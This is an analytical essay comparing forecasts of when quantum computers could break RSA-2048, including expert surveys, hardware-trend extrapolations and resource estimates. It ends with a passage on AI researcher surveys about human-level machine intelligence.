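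The number hardly matters in this test, since physicists have factored 15 many times and a random number generator can do it too. The hard part is building every step from operations in which a single fault cannot ruin a logical qubit. Aaronson does not specify whether a compiled circuit would qualify. He also gave no probability, so a miss in 2028 would not show that the forecast was wrong. He had already been optimistic in *Staggering toward quantum fault-tolerance* (2023), where he wrote that first demonstrations of Shor's algorithm "should now be possible" as a milestone on the way to fault tolerance.

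No publicly known experiment had met the test by early December 2026. Infleqtion announced the first run of Shor's algorithm on logical qubits, but described it as a simplified version. In July, Quantinuum's *Scaling the Signal* (2026) reported running the quantum Fourier transform, the step that extracts the period, on up to 12 logical qubits.

The closest result came in November. *Fault-Tolerant Execution of Error-Corrected Quantum Algorithms* (Perlin, He and colleagues, 2026) reports running two complete algorithms, QAOA and one that solves systems of linear equations, using only fault-tolerant components on Quantinuum's trapped-ion machines. The 2001 circuit for factoring 15 has only two Toffoli gates, so a fault-tolerant version may not be far off.

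## The yearly expert survey on when RSA-2048 will fall

Several forecasters have given odds or a date for the breaking of RSA-2048, and the first of these forecasts is nearly due. Mosca (2015) estimated a one-in-seven chance by 2026 and a one-in-two chance by 2031. With less than a month of 2026 left, nobody has publicly broken RSA-2048, an outcome Mosca gave an 86% chance. A forecaster who had given a break a 1% chance would have done slightly better, but a single result can't show which of them had better judgement.

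The 2031 date is a harder test. Mosca's odds put the chance of a break between 2026 and 2031 at 5 in 14. Since the earlier break, which had a one-in-seven chance, didn't happen, the same odds now imply about a 42% chance of a break in the next five years.

In 2019 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine judged that it would be "highly unexpected" for anyone to build a machine able to break RSA-2048 within the next decade. The first seven years have been consistent with both the committee's judgment and Mosca's, although he thought an early break much more likely. Because the committee gave no probability, people could still argue about how wrong it had been even if a break came in 2028.

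In a mailing-list discussion of Bashiri's *BSI study "The status of quantum computer development"* (2025), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein gave 2032 as his median date for the first public demonstration of a quantum attack. He had made public bets on this at even odds in 2014, 2017 and 2023. He expects secret attacks to begin in 2029, about three years before the public demonstration.

One person's odds may reflect an unusual outlook. Since 2019 the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body for the financial sector, has published a yearly survey of quantum computing researchers. Mosca runs the survey with his colleague Marco Piani.

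### Seven possible answers

Each year Mosca and Piani ask experts how likely it is that a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit number in less than 24 hours will exist within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years. They have kept this question the same in every edition. For each period, respondents choose one of seven probability ranges. Mosca and Piani then average the answers twice, once using the bottom of each range and once using the top.

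| Answer | Bottom of range | Top of range |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely (below 1%) | 0% | 1% |
| Very unlikely (below 5%) | 1% | 5% |
| Unlikely (below 30%) | 5% | 30% |
| Neither likely nor unlikely (about 50%) | 30% | 70% |
| Likely (above 70%) | 70% | 95% |
| Very likely (above 95%) | 95% | 99% |
| Extremely likely (above 99%) | 99% | 100% |

Mosca and Piani call the lower average "pessimistic" and the upper one "optimistic", which makes sense for people who want quantum computers. Bernstein points out that the words mean the opposite for security, where a later arrival is better.

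In the 2024 survey, the numbers of experts choosing each answer for the ten-year period were 4, 11, 7, 5, 3, 2 and 0, from least to most likely. The lower average, which uses the bottom of each range, is (4×0 + 11×1 + 7×5 + 5×30 + 3×70 + 2×95) / 32, or about 19%. Using the tops of the ranges instead gives 34%.

The width of the resulting 19–34% range depends only on the width of the answers the experts chose, so it is not a margin of error. If all 32 experts had picked "about 50%", the range would have been 30–70% despite their complete agreement. The experts actually disagreed a great deal, with four answering below 1% and two above 95%.

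Mosca and Piani chose a few wide ranges because such forecasts are so uncertain. They also think that, for a very damaging event, a rise from under 1% to a few per cent matters more than one from just under 30% to just over it. But with wide ranges, a small change of opinion can cause a large change in the average. Suppose two of 26 respondents move from the 5–30% range to the 30–70% range. The average of the lower ends rises by 2 × 25 / 26 = 1.9 percentage points and the average of the upper ends by 2 × 40 / 26 = 3.1 points, even if both people only moved from 29% to 31%. Mosca and Piani acknowledge that someone who thinks the chance is 25–35% could reasonably pick either range and switch from one year to the next. In 2024 they also invited respondents to give exact numbers, but only 12 of the 32 did.

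A few respondents can also dominate an average. In 2024, 18 of the 32 experts put the chance of a break within five years below 1%, yet the average was 5–14%. The three experts who gave the highest estimates accounted for almost four-fifths of the lower figure.

### Results from 2022 to 2025

The figures for the last four editions come from the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2022* (2022) and from Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* (2023), their 2024 edition, and their *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, which came out in March 2026. The upper 15-year figures for 2022 to 2024 follow from the published counts of answers.

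| Edition | Respondents | Break within 10 years | Break within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40 | 10–27% | 31–55% |
| 2023 | 37 | 17–31% | 33–54% |
| 2024 | 32 | 19–34% | 39–62% |
| 2025 | 26 | 28–49% | 51–70% |

Marin Ivezic, who runs a quantum-security consultancy, reviewed the latest edition in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025: Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?* (2026). He writes that the lower ten-year figure rose from 14% to 28% in a year, but the 2024 figure was 19%. In the 2024 report, 14% is the upper figure for five years.

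The median estimate has risen since 2022, so a few enthusiasts do not account for the rise in the latest edition. According to Ivezic, 13 of the 26 respondents now put the ten-year chance at about 50% or more, which places the median at the border between the 5–30% and 30–70% ranges. In 2022 it was at the border between 1–5% and 5–30%.

Respondents to the 2025 survey pointed to Google's Willow chip, rapid progress with neutral atoms, and Gidney's estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would take under a million qubits. The physicist Bill Coish reviewed the obstacles facing each kind of hardware, such as lost photons, poor links between superconducting chips, and slow operations in neutral-atom machines. He concluded that they were mainly engineering problems and that somebody would probably break RSA within 15 to 20 years.

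Few respondents think a code-breaking machine will never arrive. In 2024, their answers averaged a 77–92% chance of one within 30 years, and only one expert chose an answer below 30%. When Mosca and Piani asked what might delay a machine beyond 30 years, respondents thought ordinary technical difficulty was a more likely cause than unknown physics. One respondent refused to go above 50% for any period, reasoning that in 20 to 25 years people will either have built the machine or have understood what prevents it.

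### Separating new opinions from a later deadline

The ten-year deadline gets later with each edition. It was 2032 for the 2022 survey and 2035 for the 2025 survey, so the average probability can rise even if nobody expects the machine any sooner. An expert who repeats the same probabilities each year is therefore pushing their forecast back. One respondent told Mosca and Piani in 2023 that they had given about the same probabilities every year since 2019, and that this effect was intentional.

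Comparing the panels' forecasts for the same calendar year is fairer, so the table below estimates what each panel would have said about 2035, using a straight line between its 10-year and 15-year averages.

| Edition | Ten-year deadline | Average for that deadline | Estimate for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2032 | 10–27% | 23–44% |
| 2023 | 2033 | 17–31% | 23–40% |
| 2024 | 2034 | 19–34% | 23–40% |
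| 2025 | 2035 | 28–49% | 28–49% |

Between 2022 and 2024, the ten-year averages rose by seven or eight points before rounding. The later deadline accounts for all of that rise, because the estimate for 2035 stayed flat or fell slightly. In 2025, the lower average rose by about nine points and the upper one by about 15, but the extra year accounts for only about four and six of those points, respectively. The remaining five and nine points come from higher estimates for the same year, although some of the respondents were different.

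The result for 2040 is similar. The 2024 answers imply about 43–66% for that year, compared with 51–70% in the 2025 edition.

Mosca and Piani make the same kind of adjustment in their own charts. In 2024 they found that successive surveys roughly agreed about any given year, and took this to mean that experts saw steady progress. That seems reasonable, since experts who see the progress they expected have no reason to change their dates. But the surveys would also agree if experts simply repeated their old opinions, so stable estimates are only weak evidence that the experts are well calibrated.

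Forecasters can disagree about whether a result is surprising. After Google reported error correction that worked better as the code grew, Bernstein kept his median at 2032 because he had expected such a result around then. The German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) treated the same result as a surprise. Bashiri, who works there, explained that it was one of the main reasons the agency shortened its estimate from 20 years to 16. The BSI called this estimate "conservative", which one reader took to mean that a quantum computer able to break encryption might well come later. Bashiri replied that the agency expected one within 16 years with high probability.

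### The dip in 2022 and 2023

Experts surveyed from 2019 to 2021 gave higher probabilities for the mid-2030s than those surveyed in 2022 and 2023. The decline is hard to see in the published ten-year averages, which rose between 2022 and 2023, but it appears when the answers are compared by the calendar year they refer to.

Mosca and Piani have offered several explanations. In the 2022 edition, published by the Global Risk Institute, they suggested that the 2021 answers had been unusually optimistic. Some of the 2021 distributions had two peaks, as if part of the panel had become much more confident, and respondents had also been more hopeful about funding that year. They reported in 2023 that some experts had become gloomier. One expected the most common type of superconducting qubit to "hit a roadblock in scalability very soon". Frank Wilhelm-Mauch, a physicist who has answered the survey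 for years, said the field was slightly behind schedule because nobody had yet built a logical qubit that outlasted its best physical qubit. Mosca and Piani also thought high interest rates and competition from AI for investors' money might slow the field.

According to Ivezic's summary, the 2025 edition attributes the dip to a reset of expectations after the pandemic, when venture capital was harder to get and some research programmes paused. On this view, the latest numbers return to the earlier path and then go beyond it.

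Funding probably contributed to the pessimistic turn, since respondents mentioned it at the time, but changes in the panel may explain as much of it. The 2022 edition separately analyzes the 20 people who had answered every survey, and their ten-year answers were the most confident so far. In 2023 Mosca and Piani again found a smaller delay among the regular respondents than in the whole panel, and concluded that part of the turn was spurious.

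The average ten-year estimate rose in 2023, even though the share of respondents who put the chance below 5% also went up slightly, from 50% to 54%. The average rose mostly because two people chose "very likely", an answer nobody had given for the ten-year period in 2022. Without those two, the 2023 range would have been 13–27% instead of 17–31%, close to the year before.

### Who answers the survey

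The panel had 22 members in 2019. It grew to 47 in 2021, according to the Global Risk Institute, and has shrunk every year since, to 26 in the latest edition. Ivezic argues that with so few people and such wide ranges, it is hard to tell a real change of opinion from noise.

Losing members could change the results substantially if those who leave differ from those who stay. If six of the 11 people who chose "very unlikely" for within ten years in 2024 had dropped out, and the other 26 had answered as before, the ten-year range would have risen from 19–34% to 23–41%, about half of the actual rise. There is no sign that this happened, but the headline averages cannot rule it out.

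The best safeguard is to compare each person's answers across years. Mosca and Piani do this in their reports and find more consistency among regular respondents than in the panel as a whole. But the group of regular respondents is shrinking too, from 20 people in 2022 to 18 in 2023 and 14 in 2024.

None of the 26 respondents in the latest edition works in China, though the 2024 panel included respondents there. The latest respondents see China as the most likely challenger to North America within five years. Adding one or two Chinese researchers would not change the averages much unless they knew of unpublished work and were free to take it into account. Mosca and Piani also asked how much covert research could shift the timeline. Of the 22 people who answered, most said by two years or more, and 27% said by more than three. Bernstein's three-year gap between secret and public attacks is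 therefore towards the high end of the panel's answers.

Mosca and Piani also have a commercial interest in alarming results. Mosca co-founded and runs evolutionQ, which sells products that protect against quantum attack, and Piani works there. They declare this in the reports, where they also warn that many organisations may already face an "intolerable level of risk". But they publish the question, the number of people who chose each answer and the method of averaging, so anyone can check the arithmetic. Their commercial interest is more likely to affect how they present the results and whom they invite.

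The respondents' interests may matter more. Most of them work on quantum computing, and people who think it will fail are less likely to spend their careers on it. In 2024 Mosca and Piani noted that more of their academic respondents had taken roles in companies. This probably pushes the answers towards earlier dates, though the panel still gives lower odds than some outsiders. The 2024 answers imply a 13–26% chance by 2032, whereas Bernstein gives 50%. In 2015 Mosca himself gave a one in two chance by 2031, also well above his panel's later estimates.

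Although the BSI has nothing to sell, its estimate is not fully independent of Mosca and Piani's survey, because Wilhelm-Mauch leads the agency's study and is also a long-standing member of their panel.

### New results and the choice of RSA

Ivezic's main complaint is that the 2025 survey was out of date by the time people read it. Respondents knew about Gidney's 2025 estimate, but they answered before the first designs with about 100,000 qubits appeared in early 2026. He would rather track measurable capabilities, such as the number of logical qubits and how many operations they can perform, and he promotes his own framework for doing so.

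An annual survey will always miss recent papers, but this matters less than it might seem, because respondents are forecasting a date and should already have allowed for some improvement in the attack. The new designs also assume hardware that nobody has built, and with about 100,000 qubits they take a month or more per key, which exceeds the survey's 24-hour limit. A version of *The Pinnacle Architecture* fast enough to meet that limit would still need far fewer qubits than the 2019 design, and respondents who hear of it may well forecast earlier dates in the next edition.

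Tracking capabilities also requires judgement. Published measurements can show how far a machine is from meeting a requirement, but someone still has to estimate how fast the gap will close.

The survey also has no question about elliptic curves, which is a more serious omission. In Shaw's *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface*, an analyst at a quantum consultancy argues that the focus on RSA-2048 now looks "materially misguided", because elliptic-curve keys will be vulnerable much earlier. The resource estimates for superconducting chips and for neutral atoms both support this, since attacking a 256-bit curve takes fewer qubits and much less time than attacking RSA-2048.

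Anyone who relies on elliptic curves should therefore treat the survey's probabilities as too low for their own keys. Mosca and Piani could add a question about elliptic curves and keep the one about RSA, which the comparison by calendar year requires. They have often changed other parts of the questionnaire.

### Forecasts that have come due

By the end of 2026, the five-year periods in the 2019, 2020 and 2021 surveys will all have passed, apparently without anyone breaking RSA-2048. This barely tests the panel's accuracy, since in the 2022 survey, for example, the average estimate of the chance of a break within five years was only 1–6%, and a panel with those views would expect no break by 2027. But one respondent in 2023 and one in 2024 put the chance of a break within five years above 70%, and those forecasts can be checked in 2028 and 2029.

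Predictions about smaller steps can be checked sooner. In 2022 one respondent expected error correction to reduce errors in quantum memory on several kinds of hardware within five years, but thought large computations would probably remain out of reach for ten years. Google's 2024 experiment confirmed the prediction about memory for superconducting chips.

Mosca and Piani have struggled to ask the whole panel about such steps. In 2021 they asked when somebody would build a single "scalable" logical qubit, and several experts objected that the term was not well defined. The next year they let each respondent name a milestone and estimate when it would happen. Alexandre Blais chose a logical qubit that does at least as well as its physical parts, with an error rate low enough to be useful. Tracy Northup chose repeated error correction combined with operations on 10 to 100 logical qubits, which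 is much harder. The Global Risk Institute published all the answers in one chart and warned that each might refer to a different event, so nobody can score the combined forecast, even though many of the individual milestones were specific enough to check.

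## A 2020 extrapolation of hardware records, checked against what happened

Nobody can check how survey respondents weigh the evidence to arrive at a date. Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, tried to calculate the date from measurements instead. They collected the sizes and error rates of past quantum computers, fitted trends to the records, and extended them until the hardware looked good enough to break RSA-2048. This gave a median date of 2050, with less than a 5% chance before 2039. Jaime Sevilla later worked on AI forecasting at the research group Epoch AI.

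### One score for size and accuracy

The dataset covers 52 machines announced between 2003 and the first half of 2020. For 40 of them, Sevilla and Riedel found both the number of physical qubits and the average error rate of a two-qubit gate. They left out other properties, such as which qubits are connected, although they knew that connections matter. By their two measures, a collection of unconnected two-qubit devices could count as one large, accurate computer.

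They combined the two measures into a score called generalized logical qubits, which estimates how many logical qubits a machine could support with the surface code. The score can be a fraction, so it also works for machines too small to hold one logical qubit. It starts from the usual surface-code rule, with a constant filled in:

logical error rate ≈ √10 × p × (p / 0.01)^((d−1)/2)

Here p is the physical error rate, d is the code distance and 0.01 is the approximate threshold. Sevilla and Riedel require a logical error rate of 10^−18, which they consider low enough for about a trillion steps. If p is 0.1%, raising the distance by two cuts errors tenfold, and reaching 10^−18 takes a distance of 32. In the layout they assume, a logical qubit takes (2d − 1)² physical qubits, which is 63² = 3,969. A machine with 1,000 physical qubits and this error rate therefore scores about 0.25. For any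 error rate below the threshold, the formula is:

score = physical qubits / [4 × log(√10 p / 10^−18) / log(0.01 / p) + 1]²

The error rate matters most near the threshold. One generalized logical qubit takes about 47,000 physical qubits at an error rate of 0.5%, 4,000 at 0.1% and 900 at 0.01%. The score is undefined at error rates of 1% or above, which rules out 28 of the 40 machines.

Sevilla and Riedel then chose two milestones: a score of 1 for the first fault-tolerant quantum computing, and a score of 4,100 for a machine able to break RSA-2048. The second number comes from a published circuit that uses about two logical qubits per bit of the key. They knew that Gidney and Ekerå's 2019 circuit uses about 50% more logical qubits but runs roughly a hundred times faster. Their score doesn't measure speed, so it can't reflect that tradeoff.

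### Fitting lines to the records

Extrapolating the score directly would have been very unreliable, because there were only 12 usable scores and most came from machines just below the threshold. Sevilla and Riedel instead extrapolated the number of qubits and the error rate separately and put the results into the formula. They used only superconducting machines, for which they had 39 reports from 2007 to 2020.

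For each measure, they kept only the machines that set a new record, because many papers describe machines that weren't built to compete on size or accuracy. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the values, which assumes a fixed percentage improvement every year.

To get a range of dates, they used bootstrapping. A computer draws 39 reports at random from the 39 in the dataset, with repeats allowed, so some appear several times and others not at all. It picks out the records, fits the two lines again and calculates when the score crosses each milestone. Repeating this 1,000 times gives 1,000 dates for each milestone.

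| Milestone | Score | 5% of dates fall before | Median | 95% of dates fall before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fault tolerance | 1 | early 2026 | early 2030 | early 2033 |
| Breaking RSA-2048 | 4,100 | mid-2039 | early 2050 | mid-2058 |

These ranges show how much the dates depend on which machines happen to be in the dataset. They don't allow for the trend changing, and Sevilla and Riedel warn that their own probabilities would differ. A typical draw contained 11 record-setting qubit counts and only six record-setting error rates, so the forecast of gate accuracy decades later was based on six points.

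Sevilla and Riedel tested the method by withholding the latest years of data and predicting them from earlier years. By their count, nine of ten results fell inside the 90% range, as they should. But the ranges were wide. With data up to 2018, the range for the best score of 2019 ran from 0.0013 to 0.080, a sixtyfold spread. Sevilla and Riedel also tested no forecasts more than four years ahead.

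### Doubts about the trend

Sevilla and Riedel presented the result as a soft upper limit on how fast the hardware would improve. Their model combines the best qubit count with the best error rate, even if they come from different machines. In the full dataset, machines with more qubits tended to have higher error rates than others from the same year, although this was less clear for superconducting machines alone. The model also assumes that error rates will keep falling exponentially. That decline could slow, because each improvement to a gate may be harder than the last, and once error rates are below the threshold, engineers may gain more by adding qubits.

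The forecast dates also depended heavily on the choice of data. When Sevilla and Riedel used only machines from 2014 onwards, the forecast became "substantially more optimistic", especially at the early end. They thought this might reflect a real acceleration or might just be noise. When they fitted all the machines instead of only the records, the forecast became far more pessimistic. They said these differences reduced their confidence in the main model.

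They had a good reason to try 2014, when superconducting machines with more than two qubits first appeared. Trends in two-qubit laboratory devices may be a poor guide to later machines. The headline range would have represented the uncertainty more honestly if it had included the earlier dates.

Sevilla and Riedel's dates were later than those of many experts, even though they considered their assumptions optimistic. In the 2019 expert survey, half of the respondents thought it likely or very likely that RSA-2048 would be broken by 2035. Sevilla and Riedel concluded that anyone who expected an early date had to assume that progress would speed up.

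### Whether Willow met the first milestone

Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits and showed errors falling as the code grew. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* reports that its distance-7 logical qubit used 101 of them and kept its state 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit in it. Sevilla and Riedel had described their first milestone as a proof of concept for error correction, and had given it less than a 5% chance before 2026. If Willow counts, the milestone came more than a year before that. (The summary at the end of their paper gives the year as 2024, apparently by mistake.)

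The milestone is still far away by the 2020 formula. Google Quantum AI's *Willow Spec Sheet* (2024) lists a two-qubit error rate of 0.33% for the chip used in the error-correction experiment. At that rate, one generalized logical qubit takes about 18,000 physical qubits, so Willow scores about 0.006, compared with 0.0063 for the best machine of 2019. The formula shows no progress over those five years, even though Google achieved the main thing that error correction had been missing.

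The formula is nevertheless roughly right about how far Willow is from a very reliable logical qubit. Willow's distance-7 logical qubit fails about once in 700 rounds of checks. If each increase of two in the code distance kept cutting errors by the measured factor of 2.14, reaching an error rate of 10^−18 would take a distance of 99 and about 19,600 physical qubits, close to the formula's 18,000. For a far easier target, one error in a million rounds, Google projects a distance of 27 and 1,457 physical qubits.

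So the verdict depends on which measurable condition stands for "first fault tolerance". Willow showed that larger codes work better, but a score of 1 requires enough hardware for a logical qubit that survives about a trillion steps. The two milestones are years apart. One could also argue that fault-tolerant *computing* needs logical gates, whereas Willow only stored a logical qubit. To predict the Willow result, a forecaster should have asked when the error rate would fall with each increase in code distance up to some stated size.

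### The best hardware of 2025 and 2026

The next table applies the formula to newer machines. The inputs in the first two rows come from Google's specification sheet, and the rest come from Preskill (2025), *Quantum computing in the second quantum century*.

| Machine | Type | Physical qubits | Two-qubit error rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow, error-correction chip, 2024 | superconducting | 105 | 0.33% | 0.006 |
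| Willow, second chip, 2024 | superconducting | 105 | 0.14% | 0.019 |
| Willow, 2025 | superconducting | 105 | 0.12% | 0.022 |
| IBM Heron | superconducting | 156 | 0.12% | 0.033 |
| Quantinuum Helios | trapped ions | 98 | 0.08% | 0.030 |
| Harvard, QuEra and MIT | neutral atoms | 448 | 0.46% | 0.012 |

Heron has the highest score, about five times the 2019 record but a thirtieth of the milestone. The best superconducting score would have to rise thirtyfold between the end of 2025 and early 2030 to meet the model's median date for fault tolerance. By Sevilla and Riedel's measure, these machines are improving more slowly than the model's median forecast, which fits their view that the model was optimistic about hardware.

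Experiments with error correction give a better impression of recent progress. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, tested a relative of the surface code on Helios. Each increase of two in the code's distance cut errors about twelvefold. At distance 7, a logical qubit made of 73 physical qubits failed about five times per million rounds of checks, compared with about 1,400 for Willow at the same distance. The Helios rate is uncertain because the researchers saw only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each. Hughes (2026) reported the result in *A new record in quantum error correction*.

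If the twelvefold reduction continued at larger distances, a logical qubit would need about 940 physical qubits to reach the error rate of 10^−15 in Gidney's RSA design. At Willow's rate of improvement, it would need more than 13,000. That difference is much larger than the fivefold gap between the two machines' scores, but nobody has tested whether the twelvefold reduction continues that far.

Denser codes have also started to work. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) describes another experiment on Helios, in which 20 data qubits held two logical qubits at distance 6. Each logical qubit failed about 46 times per million rounds, similar to the single distance-5 logical qubit of Lavasani and colleagues, which needs 19 data qubits.

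Ivezic (2026) argues in *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios* that speed is now the constraint, and the formula does not include it. The fast decoders that Lavasani and colleagues tested take a few hundred microseconds per round, which they describe as ten times faster than the machine produces measurements. A round must therefore take a few milliseconds, thousands of times longer than on Willow. If everything else slowed in proportion, a five-day attack would take decades.

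Superconducting machines are fast but further behind on logical gates. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) reports several kinds of gate, but only at distance 3. In its simulations, physical error rates had to fall by half before all the gates clearly improved with distance. On Helios, Lavasani and colleagues measured about 70 errors per million logical two-qubit operations at distance 5, roughly a ninth of the rate at distance 3. Those operations did not include Toffoli gates or anything else that needs magic states.

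Counting logical qubits would not have been a better milestone. Infleqtion has run 30 of them on 80 atoms, but according to *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026), the code has distance 2, so it can detect errors but not correct them. In July, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a computation on logical qubits that was beyond the leading methods for simulating it on ordinary computers. InternetUA's *Усього за 15 хвилин. Квантовий комп’ютер IBM вирішив задачу* (2026) reports that it used 70 logical qubits and 468 T gates, which, like Toffoli gates, need magic states. That is a twentieth of the 1,400 logical qubits Gidney's attack needs, but a much smaller fraction of the gates, because the attack also needs 6.5 billion Toffoli gates.

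Aaronson made a rougher extrapolation in 2024, based only on the accuracy of two-qubit gates. He thought experimenters had already gone three-quarters of the way, on a logarithmic scale, to the 99.99% accuracy at which error correction becomes practical. He said it would now be surprising if hundreds of fault-tolerant qubits running millions of gates were impossible within a decade, if people really wanted them. His timeline is several years earlier than Sevilla and Riedel's median path implies, and the results on Helios make it look more plausible than their scores do.

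### A requirement that stayed fixed

The larger fault in the 2020 forecast is that Sevilla and Riedel assumed only the hardware would change and kept the requirement at 4,100 generalized logical qubits through 2058. At an error rate of 0.1%, that means about 16 million physical qubits, which was reasonable when the best complete estimate was 20 million. Gidney's 2025 design needs about 0.9 million at the same error rate.

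The number of logical qubits fell from 4,100 to about 1,400, which accounts for a factor of nearly three in the 18-fold difference. The remaining factor of six comes from a drop in the average number of physical qubits per logical qubit, including the magic-state factories, from 3,969 to about 640. Some of that sixfold drop comes from the formula, because Sevilla and Riedel assumed a surface-code layout that takes almost twice as many qubits at a given distance as the one Google uses. Their target of 10^−18 was also stricter than Gidney's 10^−15, but relaxing it would have reduced their total by only about a third.

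A machine just large enough for Gidney's attack would score about 226, well short of 4,100. If the median forecast rises steadily on a logarithmic scale from 1 in early 2030 to 4,100 in early 2050, it passes 226 in about 2043. The same method moves the early end of the range from 2039 to about 2035. The model's own dates would be somewhat earlier, because its curve rises fastest at the start.

One published attack therefore moved the median by about seven years without any change in the hardware trend. Sevilla and Riedel had listed three ways their model was too optimistic about hardware. Holding the requirement fixed made the model too pessimistic, so "under 5% before 2039" is a much weaker claim than it sounds. They could not have foreseen Gidney's design, but they could have let the requirement keep falling at some uncertain rate, since estimates of it had already fallen a long way by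 2020.

### When both curves move

If the largest suitable machine has Willow's 105 qubits and an attack needs one million qubits, machines must grow about 9,500-fold, or 13.2 doublings. If their size doubles every year, that takes 13.2 years.

If the requirement also halves every 1.4 years, its average pace between the 2019 and 2025 estimates, the gap shrinks by 1 + 1/1.4 = 1.71 factors of two per year and closes in 13.2 / 1.71 = 7.7 years. Counting from May 2025, that moves the date from mid-2038 to early 2033. The table repeats the calculation with other rates.

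| Requirement | Machines double every year | Machines double every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at one million | 13.2 years | 33.0 years |
| Halves every 20 years | 12.6 years | 29.4 years |
| Halves every 4 years | 10.6 years | 20.3 years |
| Halves every 1.4 years | 7.7 years | 11.9 years |

These inputs are only illustrations, and past growth doesn't show which to use. Google's leading chip went from 53 qubits in 2019 to 105 in 2024, about one doubling. IBM went from 53 qubits in 2019 to a later machine with 1,121, more than four doublings. Starting from 1,121 qubits instead of 105 would subtract 3.4 years from the first row of the yearly-doubling column, but extra qubits help only if their error rates are low enough.

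The pace of 2019 to 2025 can't simply continue. In the 7.7-year case, the two curves meet at about 22,000 physical qubits. Divided among 1,400 logical qubits, that is about 16 each, fewer than the 17 in the smallest surface code that can correct an error. *Realizing the Promise of Quantum Computing* (Oliver, 2026) gives an example with a physical error rate of one in a thousand. In that example, the 17-qubit code has a logical error rate of two in a thousand, which is worse than using no code. Even 577 physical qubits per logical qubit reduce the rate only to 4 × 10^−9, while the RSA attack requires about 10^−15.

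An attack with far fewer logical qubits would change this, but nobody has published one. Some of the earlier reduction in qubits also came from letting the attack run for five days instead of eight hours, and designers can't keep extending the running time indefinitely. Gidney saw no way to reach 100,000 qubits under the same assumptions.

Progress has already fallen behind the extrapolation. If the number of qubits required had kept halving every 1.4 years after May 2025, it would have been about 480,000 by November 2026, but the best published designs for the same hardware still needed close to a million. This comparison excludes the designs with 100,000 qubits or fewer because they assume other kinds of hardware. A halving time of several years seems easier to defend than either 1.4 years or no improvement.

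### Hardware models and surveys still disagree

*Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, June 2026) estimates when a quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin, allowing both the hardware and the number of qubits required to change over time. Its model draws random values for each input many thousands of times. The number of physical qubits in the best machine doubles every 1.0 to 2.5 years, and the number required halves every 4 to 20 years. The model also adds a delay of 2 to 12 years between having enough physical qubits and getting them to work together as a fault-tolerant machine.

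This hardware model centres on about 2052, whereas the expert surveys centre on 2038 to 2040. Gershteyn and Alber gave the two equal weight, which produced a combined forecast with two peaks. Its median, about 2046, falls in the dip between them and is not especially likely under either method. Gershteyn and Alber therefore recommend using the probabilities for particular years rather than the median. These are about one in six by 2035, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050.

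The peak is probably later largely because of how much hardware they think an attack might need. They cite estimates from 0.5 million to 320 million physical qubits, the highest from a 2022 design that had to finish within an hour. If hardware starts at 1,100 qubits and the other inputs are set to the middle of their ranges, a requirement of 0.5 million qubits gives a date of about 2047, and a requirement of 13 million, midway between the extremes on a logarithmic scale, gives about 2054. Someone who trusts the recent low estimates would therefore expect a date several years earlier than 2052, even with the same assumptions about hardware growth and delay.

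The surveys also ask about RSA-2048, not elliptic curves, which are easier to break, so the disagreement about Bitcoin's curve is probably wider than it looks. The surveys are not fully independent evidence either, because the respondents have seen much of the same hardware data and many of the same resource estimates.

Gershteyn and Alber had no principled reason to prefer either method, and the choice of weights strongly affects the forecast. Giving the surveys a quarter of the weight instead of half puts the chance of a break by 2035 at about 8% and the median at about 2050. Giving them three-quarters raises the chance to 24% and moves the median to 2041.

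## Expert surveys on when AI will match humans

Surveys of AI researchers ask about a vaguer event than the breaking of RSA-2048, but they have far more respondents than Mosca and Piani's quantum survey. Some of the smaller achievements they ask about have already happened, so those forecasts can be scored against results.

The longest-running series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. Her team contacts people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted in 2016 replied, or 21%. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents. For the 2023 survey, the team widened the pool from two publication venues to six and paid people to take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024)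 reports that this survey had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those contacted.

The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other respondents, chosen at random, get a question about "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Each person gives three estimates, such as a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 60% within 40. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's estimates and average the curves. The headline date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

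| Survey | Respondents | Machine intelligence, 10% chance | Machine intelligence, 50% chance | Full automation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

### Thirteen years earlier in fourteen months

The date by which respondents gave machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those last two surveys. Surveying authors from more venues doesn't seem to explain the change, because respondents from the two original venues gave very similar answers to the rest.

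Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave machine intelligence a 50% chance moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The shift is large, but it looks larger because the 2022 forecast rises slowly, from 10% in 2029 to 50% in 2060, or about 1.3 percentage points a year. A straight line between those points gives about 33% for 2047, so the estimated chance of machine intelligence by that year rose by about 17 points.

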